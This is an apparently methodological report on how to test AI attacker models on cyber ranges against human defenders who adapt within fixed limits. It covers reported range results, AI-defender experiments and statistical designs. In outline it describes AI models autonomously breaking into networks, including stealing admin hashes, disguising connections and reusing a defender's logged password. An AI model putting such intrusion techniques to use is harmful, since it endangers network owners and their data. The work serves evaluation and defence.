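# Testing AI attackers against human defenders who adapt within fixed limits

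## Why AI attackers are tested against people, and what it means to limit those people

An AI intrusion test measures how far an AI model can get in breaking into a computer network on its own. The testers give the model a computer to work from, a set of hacking tools and a goal, such as obtaining a particular administrator's password. The AI attacker is the model together with its tools and instructions. Its target is a cyber range, a network of virtual machines that engineers build for attack and defence tests and isolate so that a successful attack harms nobody outside it. Governments and AI developers use these tests to judge what a new model could do if someone misused it.

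In the conventional design, nobody defends the network while the attacker works. Many real organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), whose staff watch for alerts and respond to intrusions. Testers can copy this by putting human defenders, called the blue team, into the range. But if the defenders may do whatever they like, no two runs of the test are alike, and an apparent difference between two AI attackers may come from what the defenders did differently. If the testers script the defence instead, every attacker meets the same rules, but the rules cover only what their author foresaw. A middle option is to let people defend using their own judgement, within limits on time, tools, permissions or events that the organisers set in advance. The question is whether these limits make two AI attackers comparable without removing the adaptation that was the reason for using people.

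### Zero Energy, an attack that nobody was watching

At the start of December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, published results from its hardest cyber range so far. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the set-up. AISI and SpecterOps, an American security company, built the range without planting a route through it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on cyber defence, helped to review its security. The network has three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate, management and research use. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic, keeps a dedicated workstation for administrators and runs automatic protection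 software on its machines.

The attacker began on a machine with network access and hacking tools but no account in the company's Windows domains. Its goal was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's built-in administrator. AISI gave the models this objective and nothing else.

GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs; an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

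The range completely separates both Astra models from Sol, but it does not separate the Astra models from each other by success rate. Twelve wins in twelve are compatible with a true success rate above about 78%, and eleven in eleven with one above about 76% (one-sided 95% bounds). The remaining difference between the Astra models is in effort, with a median cost of $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older, which also took longer.

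Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be elsewhere. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, though this caveat should not apply for long, because the NCSC expects freely downloadable models of similar skill during 2027. One Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well inside virtual machines, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the range's router also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected servers directly, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI plans to correct this and to test attacks that start both outside and inside the network.

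The most important omission here is that Zero Energy "had no SOC and no human or AI incident response", in Help Net Security's words. The protection software ran, but nobody reviewed or acted on what it found.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a statement about skill, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve on what the models did. But the models could do worse in a network with a working security team. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". The results also don't rule out that it could. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*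 reports Haigh's view that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. The results therefore leave open what defenders would notice, what they would do about it, and how fast.

AISI's earlier ranges had the same gap. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has its first foothold. The best known, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, acknowledges that the ranges lack active defenders and "alert penalties" (point deductions for actions that would set off an alarm). Without either, stealth doesn't improve an attacker's score. An attacker that guesses thousands of passwords scores the same as one that logs in once with the right password,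 if both reach the same step.

### What an active defence does to the score

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an active defence. The defenders were language-model agents rather than people. They had administrator access and could read logs, change passwords and firewall rules, and cut off machines. The attacker in every defended session was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 that newer models have since surpassed.

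The first experiments ran 60-minute sessions on two networks from MHBench, an open-source test platform. Each machine held a "flag", a planted file that proves access. On the smaller network, which had six machines, the attacker took all six flags when there was no defender. It took four when a defender guarded one of the two web servers, because it got in through the other, which had the same flaw. It took none when every machine had its own defender or when a single defender controlled them all. On the larger network, it took 20 of 30 flags with no defender, between 18 and 21 with a defender on one machine, and none when every machine was defended.

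Those zeros overstate how well the defenders did. On the larger network, the defenders got them by setting every machine's firewall to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. A company that did this would have stopped the intruder but also halted its own business. The results list flags, minutes to the first flag and the defender's running cost, with no penalty for taking the whole network down.

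The second set of experiments is closer to an ordinary office. It used two more complex scenarios, of about 20 and 15 machines, from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises and employs some of the co-authors. The defender got a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. On a corporate network with no defender, the attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in 4 hours 11 minutes. Against a defender that also ran on Opus 4.6, it took control of six in 12 hours 9 minutes.

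The attacker still won control of the Windows domain. The defender detected 6,192 attempts to guess passwords and blocked the address they came from. It also changed every password in the domain, but it left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the defender's password-change commands in the logs, and used a new administrator password that appeared in them.

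Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then repeated the corporate scenario with a smaller model, alias2-mini, as defender. It detected the attacker after about 20 minutes instead of two hours, but it changed no domain passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. On the same network, the same attacker had taken six against the previous defender.

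The other commercial scenario, two organisations already infected with malware, shows how easily a tester can give the defenders too much credit. With no defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the whole scenario. Against either defender, it took no machines. But alias2-mini had put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, and the authors attribute the result mainly to strong passwords and other existing protection. Even with no defender, the attacker had taken only three machines in a session of roughly the same length.

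The paper's summary puts the attacker's success under defence at 0 to 55%, but against the weaker defences the attacker captured up to 67% of the flags on the small network and 70% on the large one. Each defended set-up in the commercial scenarios was run only once, so we don't know how much results would vary between runs. The experiment is good evidence that an active defence can greatly change an attacker's result and that the size of the change depends on what the defender does, but it doesn't measure anything about human defenders.

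There are at least two reasons to test AI attackers against people, even though AI agents can also defend and people are slow to recruit and get tired. First, Haigh's question concerns a security operations team, and in most organisations that still means people. AI agents may well share some of their faults (the authors compare the forgotten factory password to the oversights of human blue teams), but finding out requires testing people. Second, an AI defender improves whenever its underlying model does. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count this as a virtue because the test stays hard, but it also makes this year's attacker harder to compare with next year's. Human teams change too, but probably not every few months.

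### The same incident under a script and under free play

Suppose an AI attacker has stolen an accounts employee's password. At ten past two, it logs in to a file server with the password and starts copying a folder of contracts.

A scripted defender is a defence whose responses are fixed before the session starts. A session is one run of one attacker against one defending person or team. Suppose the script disables an employee's account ten minutes after it logs in to the file server from a machine it has never used before. An attacker that logs in from a new machine has ten minutes to copy files, but one that first takes over the employee's own computer and logs in from there never triggers the rule and can keep copying until the session ends. Scripts can be far more elaborate, with many branches, but nobody makes decisions during the attack. The advantage of a script is repeatability,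 which is how closely results agree when testers run the same attacker again under the same rules. Repeatability won't be perfect, since an AI attacker may try something different on its second attempt, but the defence adds no variation of its own.

The weakness shows when the attacker does something new. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Someone writing a script for that network in November would have had to guess at techniques that its builders had not thought of.

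Free play is defence in which people may take any action open to them in the setting. Suppose an analyst sees a login at ten past two and finds it odd that someone in accounts wants the contracts. She phones the employee, played by a member of the exercise staff, and learns that he is at lunch. She may then disable the account, leave it alone for an hour to see where else the intruder goes, or disconnect the file server, which also cuts off everyone who needs it. Because she didn't rely on a rule about unfamiliar computers, she could catch the attacker even though it used the employee's own machine. But her colleague on the next shift may not notice the same login, and the attacker would then score higher even though it did nothing differently.

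### Limits that leave the judgement in place

In this report, "bounded free play" describes defence in which people choose freely within limits fixed before the session. Exercise control, the neutral staff who run the session and can stop it, enforces four kinds of limits.

- A response-time budget is a fixed rule on how soon, how long or how often defenders may act, so that the analyst might have to wait five minutes after an alert before she touches the account.
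- A restricted toolset is a fixed list of the information sources and actions that defenders may use, perhaps login records and the power to disable accounts, with no means of inspecting the file server itself.
- Staged escalation permission is a rule that makes stronger responses available only when a stated condition holds, for example that she may disconnect the server once she has found a second stolen account.
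- Scheduled injects are events that the organisers introduce according to a plan, such as a call from a manager at half past two who insists that the file server stay up.

An organiser can combine these limits and set each one loosely or tightly. The analyst hardly notices a loose time budget, but if her only tool is a button that disables one account, she can do little more than a script could.

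### The case for limits, in four premises

The argument for bounded free play is that testers can run two AI attackers against people who defend within limits and learn which one would do better against people who defend freely. This argument needs four premises.

1. Free human variation hides differences between attackers. If one attacker meets the analyst who telephones and the other meets the colleague who notices nothing, the second will look stronger whether or not it is, and differences of this kind between defenders may be larger than the difference that the test is meant to find.

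2. Limits reduce that variation more than they reduce the differences. The relevant quantity is discriminating power, the difference between two attackers' results divided by the standard error of that difference (roughly, how far the measured difference would wander if the testers repeated the whole comparison). Write it as D = (A − B) / SE, where A and B are the attackers' average results. If limits shrink the difference to a fraction d of its former size, and the standard error to a fraction s, then D changes by the factor d/s. The premise is that d is larger than s. Say that free play gives a difference of four machines with a standard error of three, so that D is 1.3. Limits that bring the error down to 1.5 and the difference down to three raise D to 2. Had the same limits cut the difference to one machine, D would have fallen to 0.7, and the comparison would be tidier and worse.

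3. The adaptation that matters survives. Adaptivity is change in the defenders' actions caused by what the attacker does. The premise allows that limits remove some of it. It requires that the analyst can still treat an intruder on the employee's own computer differently from an intruder on a strange machine, and can still respond to a trick that nobody had planned for.

4. A ranking found under limits holds without them. If attacker A beats attacker B when the analyst must wait five minutes and may not disconnect the server, then A also beats B when she may act at once and do as she likes.

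The premises about variation and differences concern precision, so both could be true of a test that precisely measures the wrong thing. Surviving adaptation also does not guarantee that the ranking carries over. Suppose attacker A copies files quickly and noisily, while attacker B is slow and hard to spot. A five-minute wait helps A a lot but makes little difference to B. Even if the analyst adapts to each attacker as cleverly as the rules permit, A may come out ahead only because of the wait.

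## How repeatable a test can be when the opponent is a person

The first premise is that variation among unrestricted human defenders hides differences between AI attackers. Some variation would remain even if every defender were identical, because an AI attacker acts differently from run to run. This remaining variation is easiest to see in a range that nobody defends.

### How much an AI attacker varies on its own

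AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, ten times on The Last Ones, its undefended 32-step range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the whole attack three times and completed 22 steps on average, so the other seven runs must have averaged about 18. If all seven had stopped at the same step, the standard deviation would be about 6.9 steps, or at least 6.6 after allowing for rounding in the published average. The true spread was probably larger, since the seven runs probably stopped at different steps.

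The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, six fewer than Mythos Preview. With ten runs and a standard deviation of at least 6.6, the average for Mythos Preview has a standard error of at least 2.1 steps. So the gap is about three standard errors at most, even if Opus 4.6's results did not vary at all. That is enough to believe that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, but a somewhat smaller gap might not be. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If two attackers were equally good, results at least this far apart would turn up about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test).

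Other papers also report that AI agents' results vary between runs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested frontier systems on several cyber ranges, lists "high run-to-run variance" among their weaknesses. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that, on tasks unrelated to hacking, about 54% of the variance in agents' scores was noise between runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and concluded that many published improvements are no larger than this noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the variation on the same benchmark at 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A SWE-bench score averages over hundreds of tasks, which cancels out much of the luck, but a session on a cyber range is one long task that a single early mistake can decide.

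This noise weakens one comparison from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, in which the attacker took 11 machines on the undefended corporate network but six when the stronger AI defender guarded it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also list an earlier undefended session on that network, in which the attacker took six machines in 5 hours 4 minutes. If both undefended sessions started afresh, the attacker's own results varied as much as the apparent effect of the defence. If the second continued from the first, the attacker needed more than nine hours to take the 11 machines, not the four hours that the paper lists for the second session. Either way, I would put little weight on the difference. Noise is a less plausible explanation for the sessions in which the defenders kept the attacker from taking anything.

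Runs with the same score can also differ in length. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, but its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, as Engadget reports, against a median of 15.4 hours. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. Runs this long are awkward for a test against people. If a session lasted one eight-hour shift, more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would be unfinished when it ended. The testers would have to score partial progress or bring in a second shift of different defenders.

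The attacker's own variation is cheap to measure. AISI puts the cost of a full-length range run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 20 runs with no defender would cost about $1,700. Testers could use those runs to roughly estimate the variation before recruiting anyone, although it may change once a person is defending.

### What people add

The analyst who phones the accounts department would probably hold back any attacker better than the colleague who notices nothing. This difference in skill moves every attacker's score in the same direction.

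A defender may also be better at stopping one attacker than another. Suppose the analyst reads Windows login records well but knows little about web servers, and the reverse is true of her colleague. Even if their average skill is identical, she does well against an attacker that steals passwords and badly against one that breaks in through the company's website, while he does the opposite.

The analyst's behavior also changes from one session to the next. She might look at the right log at ten past two on Tuesday and be on the phone at that time on Wednesday. She learns as she goes, and she gets tired after several hours.

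People who organise cyber exercises have dealt with these differences for years, usually because they want a fair contest between defenders. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range*, by Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, describes a Czech exercise that they ran six times between 2015 and 2017, with six defending teams each time. Every team got its own copy of the network, and the attackers, who were human professionals, followed a fixed scenario to load the teams equally. The organisers also asked participants to assess their own skills beforehand and spread the experts across the teams. These methods are useful for an AI test too, but they make the teams only roughly equal because the self-assessments may be inaccurate.

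Testers need many participants if each condition has its own group. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, recruited 83 software and IT workers through an online marketplace to play a simple game of cyber defence, and analysed the results of the 80 who finished. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one of six points in a network to protect while a learning algorithm (not a language model) chose one to attack. Half the players also saw forecasts of where the attack might go. *Bounded Reasoning* reports that two groups of 40 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.63 standard deviations. In the last ten rounds, the players with forecasts protected slightly more data, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit. Players also chose which version of the game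 to join, so even a clear difference might have reflected who joined each version rather than the forecasts.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had a similar problem with people on the attacking side. They randomly assigned 157 participants to attack with or without AI help. On the easiest task, AI help raised the completion rate among novices by 18 percentage points, but the estimated effects on completing an attack were generally not statistically significant, partly because almost nobody finished the harder tasks with or without AI. Even so, the study shows that a comparison between separate groups can include many participants and still be inconclusive.

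Neither study measures how much defenders vary against an AI attacker in a realistic network. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) put five people in a realistic range against an automated attack tool, across two attack settings. That is far too few people to estimate how much defenders vary. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for frontier AI attackers, so the numbers in the next part are invented.

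### Splitting a score into its parts

Write the result of one session, in steps completed by the attacker, as a sum:

result = mean + attacker + defender + attacker-by-defender + residual

The mean is the average score over all attackers and defenders. The attacker term, which the test is meant to measure, is how much further than average this attacker gets. The defender term is how much this defender raises or lowers every attacker's score. The attacker-by-defender term is the extra effect of this particular pairing, such as the analyst's weakness against attacks through the website. The residual is whatever would change if the same two met again under the same conditions, including the attacker's own run-to-run variation.

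Let D, I and E be the variances of the defender, attacker-by-defender and residual terms. (Earlier, D stood for discriminating power. From here on it is the variance between defenders, and discriminating power appears in words.)

Suppose n defenders each face attacker A once, and n other defenders each face attacker B once. Each attacker's average then has a variance of (D + I + E)/n. The two groups are independent, so the variances add:

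variance of (A − B), separate defenders = 2(D + I + E)/n

In a crossed design, the same n defenders face both attackers. For each defender, subtract the result against B from the result against A. The defender term is in both results, so it cancels. A strong defender pulls both attackers down by the same amount and leaves the gap between them alone. The other two terms differ between the sessions and stay in:

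variance of (A − B), same defenders = 2(I + E)/n

Suppose D = 25, I = 4 and E = 9 (standard deviations of five, two and three steps), and n = 8. With separate defenders, the variance is 2 × 38/8 = 9.5 and the standard error is 3.08 steps. With the same defenders, the variance is 2 × 13/8 = 3.25 and the standard error is 1.80 steps. Both designs use 16 sessions, but the crossed design needs eight people instead of 16. To reduce the standard error to 1.80 steps with separate defenders, the testers would need 24 people for each attacker, or 48 in all.

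The defenders in this example play without limits on their tools or timing, yet crossing already removes the variation that seems most troubling, the gap between a good analyst and a poor one. This weakens the first premise as an argument for limits. If the testers imposed limits so strict that every defender became equally good, D would fall from 25 to zero, but the standard error of the crossed comparison would still be 1.80. Limits should therefore get credit only for any reduction in I and E, because that is all they add to a crossed design.

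The benefit of crossing depends on how large D is compared with the other variances, and the invented numbers may overstate it. E is 9 in the example, but Mythos Preview's runs on The Last Ones had a variance of at least 43 with no defender present. If E were 43 and the other variances stayed the same, crossing would reduce the standard error only from 4.24 to 3.43 steps, and the testers would need 29 defenders to get it back to 1.80. The variance with a defender present might be much smaller, for instance if good defenders stop most runs at about the same step, or it might be larger. Still, the undefended runs show that an attacker can contribute more noise than all the people in the example, and limiting the people wouldn't necessarily reduce that noise much.

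The interaction variance, I, is partly noise, but it also measures how much the ranking depends on who is defending. If A is six steps better than B on average, the interactions are normally distributed and I is 4, B would truly be the more dangerous attacker for only about 2% of defenders. If I were 25, the figure would be about 20%. A limit that reduces I makes the ranking look steadier, but if it does so by taking away tools that some defenders would have used to catch A, the test misses a real weakness of A against those defenders.

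Educational researchers call this kind of analysis generalizability theory. It splits the variance in test scores into variance from the person tested and variance from other sources, such as the examiner and the task. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* introduces it with a test of writing ability and describes two studies. The first estimates how much variance comes from each source, and the second uses those estimates to design an efficient measurement. In a test of AI attackers, the attacker corresponds to the person tested and the defender to the examiner.

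A simple pilot for the first study has several defenders each face both attackers. The covariance between their two sets of results estimates D, because the defender term is the only random part that the two results share. Half the variance of the differences estimates I + E. To separate I from E, some defenders need to face the same attacker twice. For other purposes, adding defenders is a better use of sessions than repeats. With E at 43, 16 defenders who face each attacker once give a standard error of 2.42 steps, while eight defenders who face each attacker twice give 2.52, and both plans take 32 sessions. Repeats also give defenders more chance to learn.

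The pilot also needs participants like those in the real test. Vykopal and colleagues warn that organisers who adjust their scoring after a trial run can make mistakes if the trial teams differ from the real ones in size or expertise. A pilot with students would probably give the wrong D for professional analysts.

Crossing doesn't reduce the error in a single attacker's score. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), distinguishes relative error, which affects comparisons, from absolute error, which affects the score itself. The defender term doesn't cancel when the question is how far attacker A would get against a typical security team. In the first example, the standard error of A's own average is the square root of 38/8, or 2.18 steps, whether or not the same people also face B. A crossed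 test could therefore rank two attackers well and still be a poor way to answer Haigh's question about a capable security team.

### When a smaller error makes a worse test

Suppose limits do help a crossed design by halving the standard error from 1.80 to 0.90 steps, but also shrink attacker A's true lead over B from 6 steps to 2.4. The lead could shrink this way if A's main advantage is that it notices when the defenders change a password and switches to another way in, whereas B keeps trying the old password. A can't use that advantage if the restricted toolset has no command for changing passwords.

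Discriminating power was 6/1.80 = 3.3 without limits and is 2.4/0.90 = 2.7 with them. In terms of the second premise, the limits halved the error but cut the difference between the attackers to 0.4 of its former size, so the test became worse at telling them apart. The limits would have improved the test only if the difference had stayed above three steps.

The last column below gives the approximate chance that a test with eight defenders per attacker would detect the difference, at the usual 5% significance level.

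| Design (invented figures) | True difference | Standard error | Discriminating power | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defenders, free play | 6 steps | 3.08 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Same defenders, free play | 6 steps | 1.80 | 3.3 | 81% |
| Same defenders, with limits | 2.4 steps | 0.90 | 2.7 | 63% |

Crossing raised the chance of detection, and the limits then lowered it by a smaller amount. Comparing only the first and last rows, where the chance rises from 44% to 63%, would wrongly suggest that the limits helped.

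Assuming the error can be halved is also optimistic, because I + E would have to fall from 13 to 3.25, and E includes the attacker's own variation. If the attacker's runs would vary by more than 1.8 steps (one standard deviation) against a defender who did the same thing every time, no limit on the defenders would reduce the error to 0.90. Limits can reduce the attacker's variation indirectly by removing some of the points where runs could diverge, and identical scheduled events might make the defenders more consistent. But the easiest way to make results agree is to stop every attacker at the same early step, and a test that does this measures nothing.

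Repeatability alone can't reveal this problem. A team that ran only the limited test would find a gap of about 2.4 steps with a small error, and couldn't tell from its data that the gap had once been six. *Bounded Reasoning* has a milder form of the same problem. Its score is the share of data protected, and a player can lose at most one of the six points in each round, so all players scored near the top of the scale. Aref and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves little room to tell the groups apart.

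### What defenders learn from the first attacker

The drawback of crossing, where each defender faces more than one attacker, is that people remember earlier sessions. By the second session, the analyst knows where the logs are, which alerts are usually false and where the contracts are kept. She may also have learned how AI attackers behave. Even in the simple game in *Bounded Reasoning*, players were more likely to choose the same point again after a successful defence than after a failure. If people react to the previous round in a game like that, an analyst will surely carry something over between attackers.

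Suppose attacker A normally completes six more steps than attacker B, and a defender's experience from the first session reduces the second attacker's total by four steps. If every defender faces A first, B always meets an experienced defender, and the measured gap grows to ten steps. If every defender faces B first, the gap shrinks to two. Adding more defenders in the same order would not help, since every measurement would be off in the same direction.

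The standard remedy is to counterbalance the order, so that half the defenders meet A first and half meet B first. The four-step advantage then helps each attacker equally often, and the average gap is six again. The analysis also has to account for order. Otherwise the difference between gaps of ten and two is treated as random variation between defenders, which makes the standard error too large. Fatigue has the opposite effect to learning but cancels in the same way. Holding the two sessions on different days should reduce fatigue.

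Counterbalancing the order of attackers works only if defenders learn equally much from both. Suppose attacker A gets six steps further than attacker B against defenders who have met neither. A is noisy and sets off dozens of alerts, so defenders learn a lot about how such attacks unfold, and those who have met A hold B to five fewer steps. B is quiet, and defenders who have met it hold A to only one step fewer. The measured gap is then 6 + 5 = 11 steps for defenders who start with A and 6 − 1 = 5 for those who start with B. The average is eight, which overstates A's lead by two steps. In general, the bias is half the difference between the two learning effects, and it favours the attacker that defenders learn more from.

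The testers could check for this by comparing only the first sessions, which no earlier attacker has affected. But they would then lose the comparison of each defender against both attackers. With eight defenders, only four would have met each attacker first, and the standard error of the first-session comparison would be 4.36 steps, too large to detect a bias of two steps. It is better to reduce the learning by giving defenders a practice session against a third attacker before the test begins. People usually learn most at the start, so they would then improve less between the two real sessions. Vykopal and colleagues gave their teams several hours with the network before the exercise, for a related reason.

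If both sessions use the same network, a defender who discovered a factory password on the monitoring system in the first session will change it within a minute of starting the second. So each session should have a new network with the same kinds of machines and weaknesses, but with different names, addresses and passwords, and with the weaknesses in different places. Two networks are never exactly equally hard, but the testers can balance them in the same way as the order of attackers. With two attackers and two networks, there are four ways to arrange a defender's two sessions, so eight defenders allow two people for each arrangement.

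Nyberg and colleagues restored a saved copy of their network before every two-hour session and let it settle for half an hour. They also chose at random which of three minor machines to remove. This did not significantly change the score of any automated defender, which suggests that a network might be varied without changing its difficulty. However, the machines were not on the attacker's most direct route, and a person might notice changes that an automated defender ignores. A convincing second network would probably have to differ more.

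The AI attacker is easier to reset than the human defenders, because testers can start each session with a new copy of the model and empty notes. They still need to check that nothing from earlier sessions remains in the attacker's tools or working files.

### Defenders who try harder against one attacker

The calculations so far assume that defenders make the same effort in every session. In February 2025, Anthropic entered its Claude model in the qualifying round of the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. With the roles reversed, Claude defended a network for eight hours, as the student teams did, while the organisers' attackers tried to break in. Claude came 10th of 28, but Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) adds that Claude "was not targeted as aggressively as the human teams".

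Anthropic doesn't say why the attackers put less pressure on Claude, or how much less. They may have found the human teams more interesting, or thought the contest was really for the students. Claude's 10th place is hard to interpret because we don't know where it would have placed under equal pressure. In the regional round that followed, Claude also had no physical equipment, such as security cameras, to defend, because Anthropic could not copy that part of the students' set-up. We can learn little about current models from these 2025 results, but the people running a contest today could ease off in the same way.

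In an AI intrusion test, defenders might concentrate when they hear that they are facing the newest model and relax against last year's. If this lets the older attacker, B, get two steps further than it otherwise would, a six-step gap between the attackers will measure as four, whether the test uses eight defenders or 800. Crossing the design, so that each defender faces both attackers, doesn't help, because every defender may relax against the same one. The extra steps go into the statistical model's attacker term, where they can't be distinguished from skill.

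The people who run the attacker can cause the same problem. In another contest in 2025, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, and it finished 30th of 161 teams. Anthropic estimates that it would have finished 22nd if it had started on time. In the qualifying round, staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of one of its tools. If one company's operator is more careful than another's, the test partly compares the operators.

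The obvious protection is blinding, which means that the people involved do not know which attacker they face. Exercise control could label the attackers with random codes and tell the defenders only that an AI system may attack. The staff who enforce the limits and score the results should work from the same codes, since a referee who expects the new model to win may be more likely to decide doubtful cases in its favor. The testers could also include some sessions with no attack, so that nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find. These sessions would probably be few, because they take as much of the defenders' time as real ones.

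Even if blinding hides the attackers' names, an experienced defender may well guess which is newer from their behaviour, for example if one works three times as fast as the other. A defender who speeds up because the intruder is fast is adapting to what the attacker does, which is why the test uses people. But it is a problem if defenders change their effort because of the attacker's reputation. A rough check is to ask each defender, after both sessions but before revealing any scores, which session had the newer model. If all eight defenders were only guessing, seven or more would be right about 3.5% of the time. Even that many correct answers wouldn't prove that the blinding failed, because the defenders may have noticed which attacker did more damage and inferred that it was the newer model.

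Testers could also record effort directly, for example by counting the alerts each defender opens and the minutes she is active. A large difference in these counts between attackers would be a reason to look closer, but it wouldn't prove that defenders tried harder against one attacker than another. A stealthy attacker sets off fewer alerts, and a defender with no alerts to open can look much the same in the logs as one who isn't trying.

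## What adaptivity is, and how to tell whether it has survived

Limits on human defenders are justified only if the defenders can still adapt in the ways that matter. To check this, testers need to distinguish adaptation from several other things that look like it in the record of a session.

Suppose the intruder on the file server copies contracts quickly in some sessions and slowly in others. An analyst who disables the stolen account in 70% of the fast sessions and 30% of the slow ones is adaptive, because what she does depends on what the intruder does. Let h be everything she has seen the intruder do so far, and let a be her next action. She is adaptive if the probability of that action given what she has seen, P(a | h), changes with h.

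Other defenders could leave similar logs without adapting. One might disable the account at random in half of all sessions, whatever the intruder does. Another might change every administrator's password at the start of each session, which is skilful but the same against every attacker. And if one defender always disables the account while another always watches, their combined record is mixed even though neither responds to what the intruder does.

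AI attackers also react to defenders, so a correlation between their behavior doesn't show which caused the other. If an intruder slows down after the analyst disables an account, the logs will link slow intruders with disabled accounts, even though the intruder's speed didn't affect her decision. Testers can rule out this reverse effect by assigning attackers to defenders at random. If defenders facing one attacker then behave differently from those facing another, by more than chance would explain, the attackers must have caused the difference.

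By this definition even a script adapts a little. For example, a rule that disables an account after a login from a strange machine makes the defence depend on what the attacker does. *Cyber Wargaming* (Haggman, 2019) quotes Peter Perla's definition of a wargame, which requires events and players' decisions to affect each other. A script with enough branches comes close to meeting that definition too. Testers therefore need to know what kind of adaptation is left to defenders under limits, not just whether they adapt at all.

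### Choosing, revising and inventing

The simplest kind of adaptivity is choosing among known responses. The analyst sees an intruder using the accounts employee's login on the file server. Her team's handbook lists three options: disable the account, disconnect the server, or watch. She disables the account because the intruder is copying files quickly. She might have chosen to watch if the copying had been slower.

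She may also revise a belief about what the attacker wants. Suppose she chose to watch because she assumed the intruder was taking whatever it could find. At half past two she notices that it has opened only the contracts of one supplier, a firm that maintains the heating and can log in to the company's network from outside. She now suspects that the intruder is after the supplier's login, so she turns to the remote-access system. She resets a password there, which is a step in the handbook, but she decides where to look for the next hour based on her new idea of where the attack is going.

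The defender may also invent a response that nobody listed. She writes a false contract containing a made-up password for the heating system, leaves it in the folder and sets an alert for anyone who tries that password. Security professionals have planted bait like this for years, but it counts as an invention here because the organisers had not thought to put "plant false documents" on their list. Testers who want to count inventions therefore have to write the list down before the session.

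A limit can remove one kind of adaptation and leave another. If the analyst can't write files to the server, she can't plant the false contract, but she can still work out what the intruder wants.

### What each reason for using people requires

One reason for using people was that a script covers only what its author foresaw. In the earlier example, the analyst caught an intruder that the script had ignored, because she phoned the employee. Once she knew that a normal-looking login was not the employee's, she could use a listed response. An unforeseen attack does not always require an unforeseen defence, and revising beliefs is probably enough in most cases. Defenders need to invent a response only when nothing on the list would help.

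The answer to Haigh's question, whether a model could evade a capable security operations team, depends on the mix of choosing, revising and inventing that real teams use. Nobody seems to have measured that mix, but if teams mostly follow handbooks, a test in which defenders can only choose might represent them quite well.

Another reason was that human teams probably change more slowly than AI defenders. Changing slowly does not require adaptivity, and a script would change even less.

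Software defenders can adapt too, so adaptation alone is not a reason to prefer people. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) lists several simulators, including CybORG, CyGym and Cyberwheel, in which software attackers and defenders both learn. The case for using people has to be that they adapt differently, and there is some evidence that they do. In the six-point defence game that Aref and colleagues ran, players who had just defended successfully chose the same point again 36% of the time if they saw forecasts of the attack and 27% if they did not. After a failure, the figures were 13% and 8%. Random choice would give 17%. Automated defenders in the same game showed no comparable pattern. Replacing the people with learning software would have changed the kind of adaptation the attacker faced. The change would not necessarily have been for the worse, since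 avoiding a point just because the last defence failed is not obviously wise.

### Different attackers from the same start

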